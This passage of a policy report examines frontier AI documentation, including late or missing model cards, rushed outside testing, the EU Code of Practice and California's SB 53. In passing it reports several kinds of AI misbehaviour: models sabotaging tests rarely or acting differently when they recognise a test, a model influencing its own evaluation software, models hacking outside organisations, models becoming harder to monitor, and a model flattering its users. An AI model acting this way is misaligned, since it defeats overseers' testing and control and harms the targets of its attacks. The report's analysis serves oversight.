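The testers mainly argue that a short test can find no problems without providing much evidence that there are none. AISI said its three-day test could have missed sabotage by Opus 4.6 if the model did it extremely rarely, waited until it was confident of not being caught, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. The institute had also tried only a limited number of scenarios. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of severe risks, nearly seven times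 as long as AISI had.

Anthropic's own staff were short of time too, and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own results, a risk it considered small for Opus 4.6 but expected to grow. Outsiders with their own test software would be a useful check if they weren't equally rushed.

Developers have a strong case against holding back a finished model for a month, but a much weaker one against giving testers an early version. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. Testers can develop their experiments on an early checkpoint while the developer is still working on the model, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. Earlier access might have helped Apollo, which needed time to design new experiments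 but received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 only 12 days before the release.

A legal deadline would not solve the problem by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests. Under it, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The institute notes that such a rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The deadline would stop a slow agency from delaying releases, but it would also let a model through when the agency had too few staff to finish testing it.

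An easily added line would improve the release form: the tester, not the developer, would state whether it had enough time and access to reach a conclusion. Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 did roughly this. If Anthropic had written only "tested by Apollo Research", readers would probably have assumed that the model passed.

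## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: models released before their documents

Anthropic published a system card with Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could find out how briefly outsiders had tested the model. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, both leading models, without safety documents. Each company published one weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card at all.

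| Model | Public release | First card | Delay | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Its later documents imply that testing came first |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |

### Google's "experimental" release

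Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating other models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it made the model available to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that Google had promised to document such models. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering safety tests, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which require companies to be open about their risk assessments and to explain how governments and other outsiders take part. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information,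 but that hardly justifies withholding a whole report.

On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A day later, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google would collect feedback from limited use, improve the model, and publish a model card when it launched the production version. That plan is sensible for a small trial but not for a model that anyone could already use.

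### What the first card left out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentions tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results from them. Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card's few safety scores only compare the model with an older one. For example, the share of text answers that broke Google's policies fell by 3.6 percentage points. Readers can't tell whether it fell from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

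On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version, which it updated on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model.

| What a reader might ask | 16 April card | 9 May card |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model do on severe-risk tests? | No results | Results in four areas |
| What level would be too dangerous? | Not stated | A definition of each level, and whether the model reached it |
| Did outsiders test it? | Not stated | Yes, but with no names or results |
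| When did Google run the severe-risk tests? | No dates | No dates |
| Who approved the release? | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | The same council |

Google concluded in the longer card that the model had not reached any of Google's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels". But the March version had reached a lower alert threshold for cyberattacks, which meant that a later model might soon cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The model solved only 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in the main test, so the alert didn't mean that the release was dangerous. But people who defend computer networks had good reason to want this information, and Google published it only after the model had been in public use for at least 34 days.

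### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, members of the United Kingdom's parliaments and assemblies accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Press reports counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The group told TIME that it had focused on Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

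The signatories rejected the "experimental" label and argued that a model is deployed once the public can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates they tested it.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the public release, so the institute's work could not have affected the decision to launch.

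The signatories were a little unfair to complain about the "minimal" card without mentioning the longer one. But their point about outside testing also applies to the longer card. Google eventually named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Willison (2025) noted the next day that it had no model card. The timing was especially bad because the Grok chatbot had just produced racist and pro-Nazi messages. xAI later blamed a set of instructions that were missing from the system prompts it had published.

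xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, and Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, a contrast that Nolan (2025) drew in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek customarily publish such documents, according to Futurism. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

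xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August. TIME reported nine days later that xAI had still not released a safety report, so the card may have gone online after its stated date, or journalists may have missed it.

That month xAI also published a risk framework with two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.
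- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that meeting these conditions is little evidence of safety, and that xAI didn't state whether Grok 4 met the first condition. The criticism is convincing for MASK, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

xAI's statements about when it tested Grok 4 are indirect. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company describes its "pre-deployment safety testing" as largely similar to the testing in the Grok 4 card. This implies that it had tested Grok 4 before launch too, but gives no dates. xAI also appears to have added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August. Any results that depend on those instructions would not describe the product that people used in July.

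### GPT-4.1: no card at all

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But it also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, point out that OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, though not enough to prevent its release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the risks of the more capable GPT-4.1 were also low enough for release.

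OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive for severe risks, because a model is unlikely to add much danger if a stronger one has already passed the same tests. It is much weaker for everyday behaviour, because a less capable model can still refuse fewer dangerous requests or flatter its users more, as GPT-4o did that same month.

### What the promises left undefined

All three companies benefited from vague terms, which more precise wording could have settled:

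| Term | How a company used it | A clearer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Google called a widely available model "experimental" | Any access for the general public counts |
| New model | Google promised a full safety report "once per model family" | Every version needs its own results or a reason why earlier ones still apply |
| Frontier | OpenAI excluded GPT-4.1 because some of its other models were stronger | Use a fixed measure that doesn't depend on the company's other models |
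| Deadline | Google tied its technical report to general availability | Publish by the day of first public access |

The White House pledge covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*. Under a strict reading, a company would not have to publish a report on the second-best model in the world. Google and xAI couldn't easily have used this exception, because both advertised their models as state of the art.

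Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that under the "model family" rule Google would stop publishing results for versions fine-tuned for particular jobs, such as coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot, as in the invented example of the power-tool company, whose fine-tuned model began answering dangerous requests.

Google published its longer technical report on Gemini 2.5 in late June 2025, about three months after the first release. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the card 22 days later. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline, so critics could call a report late but couldn't point to a date the company had missed. California now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model.

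### Google's documents since then

In November 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on tests under its safety framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the company now puts the full results in the safety reports and summarises them in the cards. This division suits the documents' different readers, but many people will see only the card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) found that the documents on Gemini 3 Pro made a more serious case together than the card did alone.

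Documentation for smaller models often relies on documents for other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cites the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-4.1, but Google put the reasoning in a model card and pointed to the results. Later Flash cards are harder to follow. For acceptable uses, the Gemini 3.6 Flash card refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which refers them to the 3 Flash card.

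Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, is much fuller. The model card is dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's index, the same day that two Google employees published a post on the model's safety (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly in them. In this respect, Google has moved towards what the parliamentarians wanted.

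It still matters whether a deadline is tied to a model's announcement or its availability. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model, on 28 October and made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google also keeps a lot of discretion over its reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

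### xAI's documents since then

xAI was more prompt for a while. It dated the cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 to the days it launched those models, in September and November 2025. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes tests of whether the model completes harmful tasks as an agent and whether attackers can hijack it through the tools it uses.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, a set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Reusing a test makes it easier to compare models, but the test can become too easy, as OpenAI found with its own standard set. Each item is also a single request, so the test doesn't measure whether a model gives in after a long conversation.

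xAI then went back to releasing models before their documents. On 9 July 2026, exactly a year after Grok 4, it launched Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety results, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. The company, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, published a card later. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* exists in two versions with somewhat different wording, so citations need to specify the version. xAI also has a card for Grok 4.6, from August 2026.

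### Why page counts mislead

In July 2026, commentators said that recent cards ran from 26 to 319 pages and that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable report. Google had already published a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. The remark was fairer as a criticism of that card's depth, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers readers to an older card for the model's limitations and the evaluation approach. The Argon report, published three months after the remark, is much closer to what the longest cards offer.

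The length of a model card is hard to measure, even in pages. Fortune reported that the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had six pages and TIME reported eight, while the card's last page is numbered 7. About two of those pages cover safety, and much of the rest is training information and benchmark scores. A company can also make a card shorter by moving evidence to another document, or longer by covering several models at once. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares these documents, counts words and puts the GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000. Word counts aren't affected by layout, but they still leave out evidence held in other documents.

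Samadi suggests that a better test is whether an outsider can follow the argument from a measured ability to a threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on the first two steps because it defines each threshold and gives results beside it. It does poorly on safeguards because it lists measures such as data filtering without showing how well they work, a gap that a much longer card could also have.

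### Whether the document can come later

The best defence of Google and xAI is that a model card published two weeks after launch exposes nobody to extra danger if the company finished its tests and fixed the problems before launch. More time can also make the card more accurate. When Google improved its automated safety tests, its figures for the same March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro changed considerably. For example, the improvement over the older model in answers about images shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 0.8.

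But without a card, outsiders can't tell whether the company did the tests. When the first Gemini card came out with results missing, Bankston thought Google might not have finished testing, or might have decided to hold the results back until a wider release.

Google's documents don't make clear whether it ran its framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model. In the April model card, Google wrote that it had carried out its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. The May card omits that phrase and describes the framework tests separately. The change may only be editorial. But Google also said in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Its framework allows for this by setting alert thresholds low enough that models developed before the next round of tests should still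 be safe. A claim to have tested on time could therefore mean that Google had tested the new model, or that it had relied partly on tests of the old one.

Most of this would be clear if a card listed the date each test finished and the exact version of the model. Google already gives the version for its performance benchmarks, so this would take little extra work. An outside tester who had the model before launch could then confirm the dates, which AISI could not have done for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

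A company that needs more time to write could publish a cryptographic hash of its internal test report on release day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code. When the company publishes the report later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed at launch. If the company has to redact some passages, an auditor could check the full version instead. The hash wouldn't show that the tests were good, but it would stop a company from running them after launch and claiming they were done earlier. The report would also have to include the system prompt and filters in use at launch.

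## The European Union's documentation form and model report

In 2025, Google and xAI could publish safety documents weeks after releasing their models because their commitments set no deadline. European law now requires developers to have their documentation ready when they put a model on the market. But most of it goes to regulators and business customers, and some stays in the developer's files unless a regulator requests it.

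### The duties and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every company that offers such a model must document it, share certain information with authorities and with developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

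Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", or dangers of large-scale harm. They must test for these risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and other attacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Act leaves most of the practical details open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets its legal duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, the Commission could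 enforce them from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories of the transparency chapter must record a fixed set of facts about each model by the time it goes on the market. The simplest way is to fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each field show who the answer is for: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities (which supervise AI products in their own countries), or downstream developers.

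| Group of fields | What the developer enters | What downstream developers get |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, model and version names; release dates; any model it started from; proof of authenticity | All except the proof of authenticity |
| Properties | Architecture, design choices, types and sizes of input and output, number of parameters | Most of it, with the number of parameters as a range |
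| Distribution | Sales channels, licence, any data or code supplied with the model | Channels open to them, type of licence, the extra data or code |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, required hardware and software | Everything |
| Training process | Main steps, key choices and the reasons for them | Nothing |
| Data | Type, source, amount, selection, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | Type, general source and cleaning |
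| Computing power | Training time; operations needed to train and to run the model | Nothing |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used in training, and how the developer measured them | Nothing |

The suggested lengths range from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. They add up to about 3,000 words, about five times the length of the new model cards in Liang and colleagues' download experiment.

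Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, only downstream developers get their part of the documentation without asking. The AI Office must request the fields it wants, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. These requests must state their legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. Downstream developers can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the model's developer normally has 14 days to answer. The model's developer must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The Code encourages developers to publish the information but doesn't require it.

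A completed form could therefore sit unread for years, though it would still be useful as a record for the developer's own staff.

A more serious weakness is that the form has no field for test results or known limitations. A developer could complete every line without revealing whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The answer about bias in the training data would be useful to a company that builds hiring software, but downstream developers don't receive it automatically and have to know to ask for it.

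### A few fields filled in

Suppose a small European company trains a language model with 32 billion parameters on 9.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

- 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (9.4 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Some of its answers would look like this:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
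|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion |
| Amount of training text | 9.4 × 10¹² tokens | 9 × 10¹² tokens | Not supplied |
| Training time | 51 days; 52,000 days of Nvidia H100 chip time | 1–3 months | Not supplied |
| Training computation | 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Not supplied |
| Training energy | 1,600 MWh | 1,600 MWh | Not supplied |
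| Intended uses | Customer support, translation, document search | Same | Same |
| Checks for bias | Counted how often the text linked 40 occupations with men or women; removed the most lopsided sources | Same | Not supplied |
| Required hardware | Not supplied | Not supplied | One graphics chip with 80 GB of memory |

The rounding protects trade secrets. A competitor who knew the exact numbers of parameters and tokens could repeat the calculation above and estimate the training cost. A downstream developer mainly needs to know whether the model will run on its machines.

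Training the model took about 18% of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company would probably not have to write a Model Report, the longer document for the most advanced models.

### The exemption for open-source models

The company could skip the form if it released the model under a free and open-source licence and published its weights, architecture and usage information. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

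The exemption makes sense for fields such as the number of parameters, which anyone can check by downloading the model. It makes less sense for the training data, because no one can tell from the weights where the data came from or how the developer looked for bias. Users of an exempt model have to rely on the training summary and any model card the developer chooses to publish.

The exemption may also discourage developers from restricting misuse. The form distinguishes free and open-source licences from less permissive ones that restrict use for ethical reasons. A developer whose licence forbids harmful uses, as BLOOM's does, therefore seems likely to lose an exemption it would keep if it permitted all uses.

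A company that changes someone else's model may become the legal provider of the new version, but it then has to document only its own changes. Those changes would be the right thing for the invented power-tool company to document, since its fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. But it published the model under Apache 2.0, so it would probably be exempt from this requirement even if it counted as a provider.

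### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report is for models with systemic risk, and it goes to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what it must contain:

| Part | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Description | How it built the model, which versions it offers, how people use them, and the behaviour specification, including the system prompt |
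| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that argument, and how the company made the decision |
| Risks and safeguards | Test methods and results, the risk with and without safeguards, the safeguards' limits, security, and plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Reports by independent testers and security reviewers, or the reason there was no outside testing |
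| Wider changes | Discoveries that could affect risk more generally, such as a much cheaper way to train models |

Every report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* probably has a tier for manipulation because reports must cover it.

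Some of these requirements go beyond what system cards usually include. For each relevant test, the developer must attach at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads them might notice that a model got a low score only because it refused to answer, as GPT-6 Astra did on many biology questions. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable changes would invalidate its argument for release, which makes those changes harder to ignore later.

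The chapter also requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. But each developer sets its own levels and decides whether it has met them. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch and might not see it until launch day.

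Developers can skip part of this work for less capable models. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also have found no other reason to expect more danger. OpenAI used a looser version of this argument when it released GPT-4.1 without a card. Under the Code, a developer that relies on the argument has to justify it in the Model Report.

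### The deadline and permitted delays

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and describing any wider changes in risk.

Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card on the sixteenth business day after release, so it would have just missed even the extended deadline. xAI published its Grok 4 card about 30 business days after release. The comparison is rough because those cards were for the public, but under the Code both companies would at least have had to explain their decision to a regulator at launch.

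Developers must update the report when something seriously weakens the argument that the risks are acceptable, such as new software tools, a better testing method or an incident involving a similar model. If they deliberately change the model, they must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed. Developers send each update, with a log of what changed and why, to the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

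The AI Office gets the full model report unless national security law requires redactions. The Code requires providers to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. When xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card in July 2026, outsiders had no way to tell whether it had sent the AI Office a complete report.

### Time and access for outside testers

The Code requires independent outside testing unless the model is "similarly safe or safer", or the developer looked for qualified testers early and found none. An independent tester can't depend on the developer financially, and the developer can't control the tester's conclusions.

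The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. This guideline covers the developer's own testers too. It isn't a strict minimum, so a developer could defend a shorter test of a familiar risk, but it would have to describe the time and other resources it gave the testers, or have them tell the AI Office directly. Having the testers report directly is better, because they have less reason to exaggerate how much time they had.

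Testers should also get enough computing power, relevant information about the training data and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules would address many of the problems outsiders had with Opus 4.6, if developers set aside the time.

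### Four responsibilities for risk

Under Commitment 8 of the chapter, a developer must divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The Code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be adequate:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages risk | A board committee or independent council |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
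| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk management and checks it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Tells the board or council whether the process is adequate | A chief auditor or similar person, with internal audit and, where appropriate, outside help |

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and make it safe for employees to challenge decisions.

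The most useful rule is that whoever monitors the risk should not also run the work that creates it. At OpenAI, by comparison, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule it. But the Code doesn't give any of the four a veto over a launch. It requires the company to describe how it decided, and leaves the sign-off to the company's own rules.

On 28 October 2026, almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

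### Who signed

When the duties took effect in August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the duties on documentation and copyright. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so the company has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. This gives Meta more freedom but less certainty about what officials will accept.

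### Burden and confidentiality

The form alone is a modest burden for a company that can afford to train a large model. The Model Report is much more demanding. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computation, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

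That seems a better way to deal with the burden than weakening the report for everyone. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail, and any developer can refer to documents it has already sent or cover several closely related models in one report.

Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets. Google signed the Code but warned that it could expose them and slow releases in Europe. The Act requires officials to keep the information confidential, and the form's rounded figures limit how many people see the exact ones. These protections are reasonable for training methods and security measures, but harder to justify for facts such as the date a test finished, which would have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

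Confidentiality also leaves most of the checking to a small office. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people in the office worked on AI safety. The chairs had supported a proposal for 100 in the safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

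### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information, test models, order a company to fix problems and have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

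Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers to the AI Office. If the answers aren't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the AI Office can test the model and demand access to it, including its source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how such tests work and lets companies respond to preliminary findings in proceedings that may end in a fine.

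The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wanted to know from some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside testers, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
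- how they monitor the use of a model after release

A developer with a good Model Report should have been able to answer most of this from its files. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expected developers to have already checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so he has first-hand knowledge of the process but also a commercial interest in it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), from another law firm, advises developers to make sure that their technical documentation, information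 for downstream developers, copyright policy and training summary are complete, current and consistent. Consistency may be the hardest of these to achieve, because different teams may describe the same training data in each document.

More than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv describes these as questions about copyright, but a Commission spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said they mostly concerned safety and copyright, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer safety questions. Some recipients had never published the required summary of their training content. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already described major developers' disclosures as vague in January 2026. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish this summary, so people outside the AI Office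 can notice a missing summary more easily than a missing Model Report.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 it became public that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's had hacked three other organisations. These incidents raise the AI Office's hardest questions so far. Under the Code, a developer normally has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

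Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk's newsletter, the office asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described in its Astra card.

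*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports that view, since it requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's development and to isolate unreleased models in secure test environments. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a court might side with the companies.

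The Commission could avoid part of this argument by looking at models already on sale. Under the Code, an incident involving a similar model can oblige a developer to update its Model Report. The AI Office could therefore ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic reconsidered their released models after July, and compare the dated change logs with what the companies knew at the time.

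## California's transparency report for new frontier models

California requires developers to publish their transparency reports, whereas Europe's Model Report goes to a regulator. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Each large developer must write and publish its own safety rules, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks them. Under SB 53, the state doesn't test models, approve launches or decide how safe a model has to be.

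SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and its approach as "very light-touch". According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, legislators then softened the bill further by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, letting smaller developers write a shorter report, and requiring some kinds of incident to be reported only if they involved actual harm.

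### Who must publish a report, and what goes in it

The law covers companies that train a frontier model, which means one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning:

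- 8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The model then exceeds the threshold, even though its initial training alone did not exceed it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | What its transparency report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages and types of output; intended uses; restrictions on use |
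| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results; how far outside evaluators took part; other steps they took to follow their own safety framework |

A smaller developer can therefore meet the requirement without publishing a single test result.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. The model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. It must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs seems to fall outside the definition. Flattery seems to fall outside it too, so a report on the April 2025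 version of GPT-4o could have omitted the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw that version.

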